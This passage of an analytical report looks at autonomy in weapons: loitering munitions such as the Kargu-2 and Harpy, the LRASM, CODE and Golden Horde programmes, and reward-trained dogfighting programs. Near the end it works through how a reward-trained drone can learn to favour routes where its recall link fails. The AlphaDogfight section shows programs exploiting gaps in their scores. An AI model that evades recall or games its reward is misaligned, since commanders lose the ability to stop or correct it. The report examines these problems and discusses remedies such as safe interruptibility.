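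Kish and colleagues then asked how readily the software should declare an object to be a target. They maximised the chance of attacking the real target while keeping the chance of a wrong attack below a cap set by a designer or mission planner. In one example, the munition would encounter an average of 25 false objects in a full search. Without a cap, the best fixed setting gives a 54 percent chance of attacking the real target and a 32 percent chance of a wrong attack. Capping the chance of a wrong attack at 20 percent lowers the chance of attacking the real target only to 48 percent.

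Kish and colleagues also let the software change its standard during the flight. Without a cap, the best strategy is to begin cautiously and become steadily less selective, until near the end the munition attacks anything it meets. They call this a "go for broke" tactic. It works because a wrong attack forfeits the rest of the search, and less of the search remains as the flight goes on. Under a tight cap, the best standard barely changes during the flight. Changing the standard improved performance by at most 3.4 percent over keeping it fixed.

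A contract that rewarded only attacks on real targets would therefore encourage a design that risks more wrong attacks as fuel runs low, even inside a fixed area. A cap on wrong attacks removes most of that incentive and reduces performance only modestly. Kish and colleagues thought that limiting wrong attacks was crucial to getting the armed forces to accept autonomous operation at all. Their simple model assumes stationary targets and known densities, and a real buyer would have to measure *q* and *r* in the kind of terrain where the weapon will fly.

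### Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor loitering munition from the Turkish state-owned company STM. It became famous because of a passage in a report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021). The passage describes an offensive that began in March 2020, in which forces of the UN-backed government in Tripoli, with Turkish support, fought those of the commander Khalifa Haftar.

The panel wrote that larger armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and other loitering munitions had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

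Many news outlets took this to mean that a robot had killed people on its own for the first time. But the passage says that the weapons did not need a data link, not that any particular attack took place without one. Its use of "or" also leaves unclear which weapons hit the troops. It reports no deaths from a Kargu-2. A later sentence about "significant casualties" appears to refer to the Pantsir air-defence systems of Haftar's forces, though The Verge applied it to the forces themselves.

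The evidence behind the passage is also hard to check. The panel's sources for that part of its report included confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, published analyses and social media. It complained that Turkey had not answered its questions about arms supplies in detail, or at all. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, a French analysis, notes that the panel gathered most of its evidence from a distance, and doubts that anyone could establish autonomous operation without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals.

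Turkish officials and the maker deny that the Kargu-2 chose its own targets:

- STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that an operator presses a button to attack and can cancel at any time before the strike, according to The EurAsian Times.
- Turkish military sources told Al-Monitor, in *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021), that their side had used the Kargu-2 in Libya several times. They said it flew to the target area autonomously, but that operators then decided on each strike.
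- An engineer who worked on the drone told CEPA's author in 2023 that its software does not let it attack without human supervision.

All of these people had an interest in denying the story, and STM had encouraged it through its marketing. The company advertised that the drone carried machine-learning software for use against targets such as a "vehicle, person etc.", according to a Verge article reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. More recently, STM described a Kargu with a seeker for radio signals as "fully autonomous". That version searches for transmitters much as Harpy does, and it is not evidence of what the camera-guided model did in 2020.

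Experts who read the panel's report differed on how much it implied. Kallenborn, the critic of the US exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, told The Verge that it "heavily implies" autonomous attacks using machine learning. Jack McDonald of King's College London thought the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, but that outsiders didn't necessarily know whether it had been. He also pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon. Kallenborn conceded that a Kargu-2 attacking by itself "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". Records from the drone or its control station, or recordings of its radio traffic, might settle the question, but none are public.

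The panel also listed a Harpy among the weapons it had identified on the government side. If Harpys flew in the offensive, a munition that undoubtedly searches on its own may have been used in Libya, even though the argument was mainly about the Kargu-2.

The Kargu-2 attracted more attention partly because it can attack people. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the lawyer Hitoshi Nasu argues that commanders could mostly solve the problem of telling soldiers from civilians by confining the drone to places where they expect no civilians. In the search model, this lowers *d*. But the law also forbids attacks on soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and these soldiers are likely to be where the commander sends the drone. A retreating force may include many of them. An unconscious soldier may look much like one taking cover on camera,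 so a tighter boundary does little to stop the drone from confusing the two.

The International Committee of the Red Cross made a similar distinction in August 2021, when it recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting others by type of target, duration, area and scale of use. It considered these proposals consistent with current military practice.

### A wide choice of target, a narrow choice of means

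Harpy selects which radar to attack and when, but it has only one way to attack. If a radar goes silent, the munition can wait. It cannot jam the radar, call in another weapon or destroy the radar's generator. It adapts when a signal appears or disappears, but only in ways its programmers specified in advance.

Boulanin describes a type of control between a landmine's simple reflex and true optimization, and gives the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that follows fixed rules but has a map of the floor. Harpy fits this type fairly well. LOCAAS would have had slightly more choice, because it was meant to choose its warhead's mode to suit the target. Even the changing standard that Kish and colleagues calculated would have altered only how readily a munition attacked, not the way it carried out the attack.

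Weapons like these can operate without communications and still have a bounded task if people set the bounds carefully. Harpy's crew fixes the patrol area before launch, so Harpy can readily satisfy the US rule that a weapon stay within its intended time and area. Its fuel limits the search, and its single warhead limits it to one attack. A full battery holds 54 munitions, so it can make at most 54 attacks.

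Some newer products also give the weapons more choice of means. STM advertises swarms in which drones detect targets, divide up the tasks and optimize their routes, each deciding for itself without a central command unit. The company says this lets the swarm continue an attack after losing some of its drones. A crew would also know less in advance about which drone will attack which target, and by which route.

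## Three American programmes for jammed communications: LRASM, CODE and Golden Horde

Weapons can have wide freedom in how they carry out a mission without choosing their own targets, as with the swarms STM advertises. Three American programmes gave weapons more freedom to plan, partly because the Pentagon expected enemies to jam radio links and satellite navigation. The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) looks for a ship that a person has picked. Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) produced software that lets a group of drones search for targets and divide up the attacks. Golden Horde linked glide bombs that could switch targets in flight, using only tactics loaded beforehand.

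### What the Pentagon asked for

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, began LRASM with the Navy and Air Force in 2009. DARPA's *Anti-Ship Missile Prototype Successfully Conducts First Solo Test Flight* (2013) described the aim as a missile that relied less on surveillance aircraft and satellites, and on "network links and GPS navigation in electronic warfare environments". Military Aerospace's *Demonstration of new anti-ship missile nears end with $175 million contract* went further, reporting that LRASM would "acquire the target independently" without precise prior intelligence. Both descriptions assume that somebody has already chosen a target ship. When the missile has less information about where that ship is, it has to search a wider area for the same ship.

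DARPA set a broader task for CODE. In a notice to industry, *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE)* (2015), it complained that existing missiles could not adapt to a changing situation and that drones were "tightly tied to human operators". It expected future wars to involve a "contested electromagnetic spectrum, and re-locatable targets". Nobody can give a drone the coordinates of a relocatable target, such as a missile launcher that drives away after firing, before take-off. DARPA's programme page, *CODE*, accordingly describes drones that would "find targets and engage them as appropriate under established rules of engagement".

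The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) emphasised speed of reaction in its description of Golden Horde. It said the bombs could respond to changes "without real-time human intervention" and alter their actions "to optimize mission success". The bombs also carried a seeker that homes in on GPS jammers. The engineers built a system that could choose only from a fixed list, even though AFRL's description sounds more like open-ended optimization than those of the other two programmes.

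### How LRASM finds its ship

A Lockheed Martin video that Scharre describes in *Army of None* shows how LRASM is supposed to work. A satellite locates a group of enemy warships. A sailor on an American destroyer launches two missiles at the group's cruiser, and a fighter launches a third at an enemy destroyer. The missiles stay in contact by radio and then by satellite until they enter a jammed area, where they follow planned waypoints and calculate a detour when they encounter an unexpected air defence.

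The ships have moved since launch, so each missile has to search the area its target could have reached. In the video, one missile detects five objects, narrows them down to three, and compares each with its stored criteria until one matches. It then drops close to the water, scans the ship again and attacks.

The prototype did much of this in a test off California on 27 August 2013. Defense Media Network's *LRASM* reports that the test used three moving, uncrewed 260-foot ships, with cargo containers stacked to look like escort vessels and transmitters that imitated enemy radars. A B-1 bomber released the missile, which flew a preset route for the first half of its flight and then switched to its own guidance. It detected all three ships by their radio emissions and picked out the one people had assigned. It then locked on with an infrared seeker and struck within several feet of the impact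 point people had programmed, just below the simulated bridge.

The missile's ability to tell ships apart addresses the old problem of hitting the wrong one. Earlier anti-ship missiles had only a radar seeker, and Defense Media Network reports that during the Cold War some missed their targets or followed decoys and then hit other vessels. A navy that was satisfied with a hit on any ship would have had little reason to pay for the extra sensors.

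Recognising the target becomes harder the longer the missile flies. A ship moving at speed *v* for time *t* can be anywhere in a circle of area π(*vt*)². Suppose the missile flies at 500 knots and the ship sails at 30. If the ship was 125 nautical miles away at launch, it could be anywhere in about 180 square nautical miles when the missile arrives. From 250 nautical miles, the area is about 700 square nautical miles. Doubling the distance therefore quadruples the area and, if shipping is evenly spread, the number of other vessels in it.

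These other vessels matter most if the assigned ship has already left or sunk, because any match is then a mistake. As with LOCAAS, a wider search brings more chances of a wrong match, so a missile can become more dangerous when it relies on an old sighting, even though its goal hasn't changed. A brief satellite update would shrink the search area again, which is one reason to keep a data link on a missile designed to work without it.

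### The dispute over LRASM's classification

Markoff (2014) turned the 2013 test into a controversy with a newspaper article, *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill*. He wrote that the missile had cut contact with its operators and, without human oversight, "decided which of three ships to attack". DARPA's programme manager, Artie Mabbett, had described the test differently, saying that the missile detected all the targets and engaged only the one the testers "had told it to".

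Both descriptions can be true. The missile decided which of three objects was its target, but people had chosen the ship it should look for. Scharre therefore considers LRASM semi-autonomous, and the Pentagon classifies it the same way, which exempts it from senior review. Scharre says the missile is unlike a teenager whose parents are away, because losing the communications link does not free it to do as it pleases.

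Gubrud (2015), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that the missile is still autonomous. It approaches an unknown ship, computes a score from noisy signals and attacks if the score passes a threshold. The threshold must be below complete certainty, because otherwise the missile would never attack. Gubrud would call any system autonomous while it operates without further human intervention, and adds that working as its owners intended "just means it hasn't malfunctioned (yet)".

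Gubrud accepts that this definition would cover many ordinary homing missiles. He would have a treaty list the familiar kinds it permits and ban LRASM outright. If a treaty allowed highly automated weapons, he suggests that it might require an operator to approve any decision to treat sensor data as a previously selected target. LRASM could not meet that condition under jamming, because it makes this decision at the end of its flight, when operators may be unable to communicate with it.

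By the directive's definitions, Scharre has the better argument, provided that the stored criteria describe a particular ship. The public evidence on this is incomplete. Defense Media Network says that operators can reliably hit specific types of ship, "potentially down to individual hull numbers". Two destroyers of one class may look and sound almost alike. If the criteria fit both, and the wrong one is in the search area, the missile may attack a ship that nobody selected. Since 2023 the directive has specified that a whole class of ship does not count as a specific target group, so a missile whose criteria fit every ship of a class would be hard to call semi-autonomous unless tactics kept the other ships out of its view.

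The makers' descriptions of LRASM have probably changed more than the missile has. According to *Army of None*, Lockheed used "autonomous" three times on its website before the newspaper article appeared, then changed it to "semiautonomous" in several places, and later dropped both words. DARPA called the missile "autonomous" in 2013 and "semi-autonomous" on its later programme page, *LRASM*. The Navy's current page, NAVAIR's *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)*, refers to "semi-autonomous guidance algorithms" that let the missile find specific targets from less precise information.

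LRASM is the only one of the three programmes that led to a weapon in regular production. It became a formal Navy programme in February 2014, and American forces have had it since 2018, according to Army Recognition. Naval News' *BAE Systems accelerates delivery of advanced LRASM missile sensors* (November 2026) reported that BAE was speeding up deliveries of the missile's radio-frequency sensors to Lockheed. LRASM shares a production line with the JASSM-ER, a land-attack missile with a similar airframe. Fortune (2026) reported that American forces used more than 1,000 JASSM-ERs in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, while 396 were scheduled to be produced for the year. Replacing them could compete with LRASM for the line's capacity.

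### How CODE's drones share work

DARPA opened CODE to bidders in April 2014. Military Aerospace's *DARPA launches CODE program for UAVs to share information and work together* (2014) lists three phases worth $14.3 million, $15 million and $25 million. The bidders were to make individual drones and teams of drones more autonomous, build an interface for the commander, and define an open software architecture that other companies could add to.

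The drones pool their abilities, so one with a long-range sensor can locate a target and guide a less capable one toward it. Several can view the same object from different angles to identify it better. They can also relay messages, help a drone that has lost satellite navigation, or attack together to overwhelm a defence. DARPA's definition of unmanned aircraft for this purpose included cruise missiles and decoys, so some members of a team might not be meant to return.

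Dividing the work is an optimization problem. Suppose drone A is 10 minutes from a radar and 12 from a launcher, while drone B is 11 minutes from the radar and 20 from the launcher. If A simply takes the nearest target, it goes to the radar, and B needs 20 minutes to reach the launcher. If the drones exchange their estimates, A can take the launcher and B the radar, and both attacks are over within 12 minutes. If an enemy then shoots down A, B can recalculate and take both targets in turn. (DARPA described drones "negotiating assignments" in DARPA (2016), and this example shows the kind of calculation involved, not the program's actual method.)

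The calculation needs very little data, which the drones may still be able to exchange when their commander cannot reach them. Bradford Tousley, who ran the DARPA office responsible for CODE, told Scharre that jamming a link over 1,000 miles is very different from jamming a link between two missiles 300 metres apart. In open space, radio power falls with the square of distance, so with the same equipment the signal would be about 29 million times stronger at 300 metres than at 1,000 miles. A team can therefore keep revising its plan after losing contact with the person who was supposed to approve it.

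### What one supervisor approves

On its programme page, DARPA said that the drones would recommend team actions to a mission supervisor, who would approve or reject them. *Army of None* describes a 2016 video of the interface. The supervisor directs four groups of drones, drawing a box on a map and telling one group to search for and destroy all anti-aircraft artillery inside it. The drones find suspected targets and the supervisor confirms what they are, but this does not authorise an attack. When the group identifies a surface-to-air missile system with 90 percent confidence, it prepares a strike plan with a photograph and a diagram showing that the likely damage would stop just short of a hospital. The attack goes ahead only after the supervisor clicks "Yes".

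This kind of approval can work under heavy jamming. DARPA told developers to assume a link to the commander of no more than 50 kilobits a second. Scharre estimates that a person can recognise a military vehicle from an image of 10 to 20 kilobytes, so the link could carry one every two to three seconds. If thirty drones each proposed a target, sending a 20-kilobyte image from each would take about a minute and a half, so the supervisor's attention would probably be a tighter limit than the bandwidth.

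Another CODE video shows looser human control. A person picks the main target, but one of two teams diverts to attack a "critical pop-up target" that appears on the way, without asking for further permission. The supervisor watches and can intervene. Both arrangements were compatible with DARPA's instructions to developers, because DARPA asked for enough targeting information to let the commander exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase from the Pentagon directive.

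Tousley did not think it was DARPA's job to choose between them. He told Scharre that whether a person had to approve every target would depend on the rules of engagement, which might be looser in an intense war. He still wanted a slow data link to keep a person involved. He conceded that software able to send a swarm on a mission might send it against the wrong target, and he worried most about whether anyone could test such systems well enough to trust them. Leaving the decision to commanders is reasonable for a research agency, but it means engineers build and test the ability to attack unapproved targets before anyone has decided whether to allow it.

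### What the CODE flights showed

The tests used small surrogate aircraft, and much of the combat environment was simulated. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes a three-week series at Yuma, Arizona, in which a commander gave objectives to up to six real and 24 virtual drones. When the testers cut communications and GPS for long periods, the drones "retained mission plan intent" and carried on "without live human direction". They searched for and engaged both planned and pop-up targets behind a simulated air-defence network.

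The final demonstration, in February 2019, consisted of four runs with six real RQ-23 Tigersharks and up to 14 virtual aircraft. The testers activated virtual targets, threats and countermeasures and watched how well the drones completed their objectives. According to DARPA (2019), older drones went back to their last programmed mission when they lost contact, while a team with CODE could adapt to new targets and threats.

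These flights are good evidence that the drones could cooperate with little or no contact, but weaker evidence about targeting, because DARPA's accounts don't give the number of wrong attacks, the share of targets found or any results from a crowded area with civilian vehicles. The Tigersharks also had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA had in mind, so a team of those aircraft would have had less time to correct an error. After the flights, DARPA handed the software to the Naval Air Systems Command, which offered it to the rest of the Pentagon.

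If a service had fielded drones that did the same thing in 2018, the directive's 2012 lost-link rule would still have applied. Unless a person had somehow selected the pop-up targets before the link failed, the drones would have been autonomous weapons and would probably have needed senior review. CODE did not need that review because it was a research programme with simulated engagements.

### Golden Horde's playbook and its three tests

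Golden Horde added a radio and software that let the bombs cooperate to an existing guided glide bomb, the Small Diameter Bomb. Before a mission, people loaded a playbook of "plays", which Janes describes as set cooperative behaviours that the software switches on or off when certain conditions are met. The bombs choose only from these plays and cannot break the preloaded rules of engagement. A planner could, for example, list eight targets in order of priority, rule out any strike within a kilometre of a hospital, and include a play that sends two bombs to the most important target if another bomb is lost.

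The tests used two bombs, then four, then six. In the first, on 15 December 2020, an F-16 released two bombs, which established contact with each other, detected a GPS jammer and checked their preloaded rules, according to AFRL (2021). The rules gave other targets a higher priority than the jammer, and the bombs worked out together which of those to attack, but they missed. AFRL found that an incorrect software load had kept the guidance commands from reaching the navigation systems, so the bombs fell on a preset fail-safe location. The team's lead researcher, quoted in Defense.info's *Air Force Research Lab's Golden Horde Swarming Weapons*, was pleased with the networking and said the cause of the miss was understood.

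The miss shows that good targeting decisions are useless if another part of the weapon does not receive them. It also shows the value of specifying a fallback, because the bombs followed it when the new coordinates failed to arrive.

On 19 February 2021 the laboratory tested four bombs. According to a copy of its release on MilitaryLeak (2021), they identified a pop-up target, followed the rules of engagement, assigned themselves to several targets and struck them at coordinated times. In the final test on 25 May, at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, one F-16 released four bombs and another released two. The bombs struck every planned target. AFRL (2021) reported that the test met all three of its objectives, which included expanding the radio network and, according to ExecutiveGov's *AFRL Demonstrates Networked Weapon Operations With Small Diameter Bomb*, receiving a new target from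 a ground station when a more important threat appeared.

The public record gives no clear reason why these bombs did not go into production. After the first test, an AFRL director told reporters that it set the stage for "transition to the warfighter", as quoted in The War Zone's *The Age Of Swarming Air-Launched Munitions Has Officially Begun*. After the last, an account in Aerotech News called the result "a satisfactory conclusion to the program". Technical failure is therefore an unlikely explanation. The Air Force may have wanted the software and radio more than this particular bomb, or may have judged that cooperation added too little to justify its cost. The bombs have no engine, so they can exchange data only during a short glide and cannot wait for a target to appear.

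### Preset plays and free replanning

A planner that composes its own course of action is much harder to test than a playbook. A drone with five options at each of ten decision points could follow almost 9.8 million different sequences, and the best one may depend on what other drones do. Testing a playbook of 20 plays under 50 conditions each takes 1,000 trials. Engineers could inspect each behaviour before the weapon flew, although the trials would not cover every combination of plays.

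With a playbook, a planner knows where the bombs can land but not which bomb will attack which target. If each of six bombs can attack any of eight listed targets, there are 262,144 possible assignments. In all of them, each bomb goes to a listed target, or to the fallback location if something goes wrong, so the planner can check those places for civilians in advance.

A playbook is less flexible than a planner that can devise its own tactics. If an enemy parked a fuel truck across the only road that a group of launchers could use to escape, a free planner might identify destroying the truck as a way to trap them. Software limited to a playbook could not use that tactic unless the playbook included it. The tactic is useful if the truck is a legitimate target, but dangerous if the truck belongs to a civilian and the software counts only the launchers destroyed.

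CODE fell partly on each side of this line. J.C. Ledé, an AFRL adviser who had earlier managed CODE for DARPA, called its concept "play-based tactics" and said that people could create new tactics fairly easily from one mission to the next. CODE's drones still had more freedom than Golden Horde's bombs to allocate tasks and replan as the situation changed.

A playbook does not guarantee a narrow goal either. The play "attack any GPS jammer in this area" would make a bomb behave much like a Harpy. Descriptions of the February 2021 test do not make clear whether people had already selected the pop-up target or had only supplied rules for recognising it. GTRI's *Collaborative Weapons Work Together to Respond to Changing Conditions* (2021), from a research institute that worked on the bombs, refers to the "last-minute identification of new targets", which could mean either. LRASM, by contrast,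 calculates its own detours but looks for one assigned ship.

### When the link fails and the target has moved

Suppose a commander assigns each weapon an enemy air-defence ship. After launch, the ship leaves its last known position, and jamming cuts the link to the commander. The table shows what the public descriptions imply each weapon would do.

| | LRASM | CODE | Golden Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
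| If it finds the assigned ship elsewhere | Attacks | Attacks | Attacks only if it receives the new position and a play allows it |
| If it finds another enemy ship first | Keeps looking for the assigned one | May attack, if the rules of engagement allow | May attack, if the ship is a permitted target |
| If it finds no permitted target | Not public | Not public | Goes to a preset location, as in the first test |
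| What its tests rewarded | Hitting the assigned ship | Completing the mission, including new targets | Hitting planned targets and more important new ones |

Golden Horde would be poorly suited to this task because its bombs normally steer to a set of coordinates, and a moving ship would not stay there. If a nearby bomb detected the ship's jamming, it might supply a new position. Without that update, the bombs could only switch targets or revert to a fallback.

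None of the three programmes appears to have included correct aborts among its measures of success. The 2013 LRASM test used three ships, one of which was the assigned target, so it did not test what the missile would do if its target were absent. A buyer could cheaply add a trial with only the two other ships and count an attack on either as a failure. For CODE, the equivalent would be a run in which every pop-up target was a bus or a decoy.

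To cope with the loss of communications, LRASM gained the freedom to change its route and search a larger area, but its goal was still to attack the same ship. Boulanin similarly distinguishes functions such as navigation from the "critical functions" of finding and attacking targets, though LRASM needs some of these critical functions to recognise its ship.

CODE's goal widened partly because of jamming and partly because DARPA wanted to hit targets that nobody could locate before take-off. With a slow link, a supervisor can still approve each target. With no link, the drones must either attack targets that no person has seen or let them escape. Golden Horde's designers compromised by letting the goal expand from one target to a list, but no further than the people writing the list allowed.

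A bounded task could have met CODE's requirement. During a blackout, drones could finish the attacks a supervisor had approved, keep searching without firing, and store photographs of anything new until the link came back. This is more practical if jamming comes and goes, as Tousley expected. But a launcher that appeared for ten minutes in the middle of a half-hour blackout would escape. A commander who cannot accept that has to let the drones choose targets, but can still limit them to one valley, one kind of launcher and the next half hour.

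## AI pilots trained by reward, and the drone aircraft bought to fly with fighters

Golden Horde's engineers wrote every play before the mission. In reinforcement learning, engineers write a scoring rule, and a program finds its own way to raise its score. The program starts by acting more or less at random in a simulation. After each action it receives the new situation and a reward, which can be negative, and over many repetitions it keeps the actions that lead to the highest total reward. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. This process is optimization in the technical sense, and it gives the program no incentive to respect anything the scoring rule leaves out.

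### The AlphaDogfight trials

DARPA held the AlphaDogfight trials to find out whether programs could learn to dogfight (fight another aircraft at close range). According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), eight teams, from large defence contractors to a four-person firm, had less than a year to train their programs. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator around a detailed model of the F-16 fighter and supplied practice opponents. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) gives the organisers' account. The teams' programs first fought the laboratory's programs, then each other, and the winning program fought a human pilot in August 2020.

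*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), by Lockheed Martin's team, describes the scoring. An aircraft damaged its opponent by keeping it inside a narrow cone ahead of its own nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. The damage per second rose linearly from zero at 3,000 feet to one at 500 feet. An aircraft lost if its health ran out or if it dropped below an altitude of 1,000 feet, and a fight still undecided after 300 seconds was a draw.

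A small Maryland company, Heron Systems, beat Lockheed in the final by 16 kills to 4. Heron's program then won 5–0 against a graduate of the F-16 weapons instructor course, call sign Banger, who wore a virtual-reality headset. Banger survived the opening passes only in the last fight and never fired a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020).

Heron's program won by turning straight at its opponent, firing as the two aircraft closed head-on, and veering away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Human pilots are not allowed to train this way. The U.S. Air Force's *AFMAN11-214* (2022), an edition of its training rules published after the trials, requires fighters to stay at least 500 feet apart and pilots to stop any gun attack made from within 9,000 feet and more than 135 degrees off the target's tail. The simulated guns worked only inside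 3,000 feet, so every head-on hit would have broken the second rule. At the time of the trials, the Center for Public Integrity reported that similar restrictions were meant to prevent accidents and to keep pilots from flying into the wreckage of aircraft they had just destroyed.

The score counted neither danger. It gave the same credit for a hit from any direction, and the rules that Pope and colleagues describe include no penalty for a near miss, so the head-on attack was a sensible tactic. It might also be sensible in a war, since these are training rules, but the trials could not show this because a program lost no points for narrowly avoiding a collision.

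Lockheed's program, the runner-up, shows how a single term in a reward can produce the same habit. Pope and colleagues trained three policies, and a fourth that switched among them ten times a second. The first policy earned points for getting behind the opponent's tail and lost points for following too closely. For the other two, the "shooters", they replaced the term for position with a penalty that depended only on how far the aircraft's nose pointed away from the opponent. That term penalized neither a perfect head-on approach nor a perfect tail chase. The shooters lost points when the opponent's gun was pointed at them, but not for coming too close, and they learned to attack "from all sides, including head on". Lockheed's program also beat a weapons school graduate 5–0.

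Lockheed's engineers knew they were allowing this, but other cases are harder to foresee. DeMay and colleagues warn that extra rewards meant to encourage good flying often encourage behaviour nobody intended. For its own programs, the laboratory instead used a series of increasingly difficult practice fights.

The 5–0 result is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can find winning tactics for a given score, but much weaker evidence about real air combat. The programs received the opponent's position, speed and remaining health without sensor errors. Two aircraft closing at a combined 1,200 miles an hour cross the scoring zone in about 1.4 seconds, which favours a program that aims precisely and reacts without delay. A DARPA commentator quoted in Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) credited Heron's program with "superhuman aiming ability",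 but only in "this specific scenario".

The task was also tightly bounded. People had chosen the opponent, the fight lasted five minutes at most, and the program had one weapon. Heron's program was strongly goal-directed within those limits, and any problem was with the means it used rather than the target.

### Building rules into the X-62A

AlphaDogfight led into DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which moved such software into a real aircraft, a modified F-16 called the X-62A. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that learned programs first flew it in December 2022. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that by September 2023 the team had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

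This time, the team developed new methods to train the programs to comply with safety and ethical requirements and to test whether they did, according to a Pentagon update quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). The requirements covered the aircraft's flight limits, collisions with the ground and other aircraft, combat training rules, and clear lines of fire.

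One way to train compliance is to subtract points for each violation, but a program can still learn to break a rule when doing so raises its expected score. If a hit earns 10 points and a violation loses 3, that happens whenever breaking the rule raises the chance of a hit by more than 30 percentage points. The program can't make this trade when separate equipment enforces the limit. The X-62A also had this kind of protection, because safety pilots on board could disengage the AI independently. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the aircraft's safety trip system with letting engineers revise a program and fly it again within hours.

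In September 2023 the X-62A fought a crewed F-16 in the air. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other, nose to nose, at 1,200 miles an hour. The training rules can allow such a pass, but they forbid firing guns head-on at that distance. The safety pilots did not have to disengage the AI in any of the dogfights. The Pentagon did not disclose who won.

The flights continued in 2024, when Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A as it responded to a simulated threat. That September, engineers tested a safety filter on the same aircraft. Such a filter passes on the pilot's commands unless they would break a limit, in which case it blends in commands from a backup controller. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the filter passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. A person was flying,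 so the tests did not show how well the filter works with a learned program that has had millions of attempts to find its weak spots.

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by a test pilot, lists what the X-62A flights left out: real sensors, jamming and other contested conditions, uncooperative opponents, and any mission beyond air-to-air combat. DARPA's follow-on project, AI Reinforcements, is meant to add several aircraft and incomplete information.

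Human pilots also train with rules for stopping. Under the Air Force's manual, a "Knock-It-Off" call ends a whole exercise when something becomes dangerous. A "Terminate" call ends a single engagement, for example when an aircraft leaves the permitted area or the pilots have met their training goal. Pilots can also signal "Terminate" without a radio by rocking their wings. AlphaDogfight's scoring had no equivalent rule, so its programs did not have to learn to break off.

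### Why the score has to cover stopping

Suppose engineers train a drone to strike a target. The drone gets 10 points for a successful strike and succeeds 80 percent of the time, so an attack is worth 8 points on average. The commander recalls half of all attacks. The drone gets no points for obeying a recall and loses 20 points for ignoring one.

With a working link, the drone does what its designers want. If a recall arrives, attacking anyway would score 8 − 20 = −12 points, so the drone turns back and scores zero. If no recall arrives, it attacks, for an expected score of 8. Each case happens half the time, so the drone's average score is 4.

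If the link is dead, no recall arrives, so the drone always attacks and averages 8 points. It obeys every order it receives, but its average score is twice as high when it can't receive any. A harsher penalty for disobedience doesn't change this, because the drone never disobeys. With a penalty of 200 points, the averages are still 4 with a working link and 8 without one.

This matters if the drone can affect its link. Suppose it can fly high, where the link always works, or low behind a ridge, where the link fails half the time. The high route is worth 4 points and the low route 6, so training will favour the low route. This can happen even if the drone has no concept of escaping control. An engineer might not notice the problem, because flying low also hides the drone from radar.

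Theorists have proposed two main remedies, one of which is to make a machine indifferent to interruption. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong imagine a robot that earns more reward for carrying boxes in from outdoors than for sorting them inside. It loses reward when people bring it indoors, which they do whenever it rains, so it may learn to stay inside even in dry weather. Orseau and Armstrong showed that some standard learning methods already avoid this mistake and that engineers can modify another to avoid it. Roughly, the machine learns the value of its actions as if nobody would interrupt it later.

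Armstrong had earlier suggested a simpler version, which for the drone would mean awarding points as compensation for obeying a recall. If obeying earns 8 points, the drone's expected score is 8 with or without a link, so it gains nothing by cutting or protecting the link. It would therefore give up the link for the slightest advantage in the mission. The amount also has to be right, because at 9 points the drone would score slightly higher by provoking recalls.

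The other remedy is to make the machine uncertain about its objective. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse a robot that does not know how much a person values its plan, but knows that the person can switch it off. If the person usually judges well, the robot gains by leaving the switch alone, because being switched off is evidence that the plan was bad.

To apply this to the drone, engineers would subtract 20 points for any attack the commander wanted to stop, whether or not the recall got through. The drone still averages 4 points with a working link. If the link is dead, attacking averages 8 − 10 = −2 points, so the drone stays away and scores zero, which means it now does better with the link working.

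| How the score treats recalls | Working link | Dead link |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty only for ignoring a recall that arrives | 4 | 8 |
| The same, plus 8 points for obeying | 8 | 8 |
| Penalty for any attack the commander wanted to stop | 4 | 0 |

Under the third score, the drone will still attack when jammed if recalls are rare enough. If commanders recall a fraction *p* of attacks, attacking without a link is worth 8 − 20*p*, which is positive as long as *p* is below 40 percent. At 10 percent, an attack is worth an average of 6 points without a link and 7.2 with one, so the drone attacks under jamming but still favors keeping the link. Estimating *p* is difficult because engineers would have to predict, before a war starts, how often commanders will change their minds. The argument also weakens if the person with the switch makes many mistakes, or if an enemy can forge a recall. The Air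 Force's manual forbids anyone imitating radio traffic in an exercise from using the words "Knock-It-Off", but an enemy would not follow that rule.

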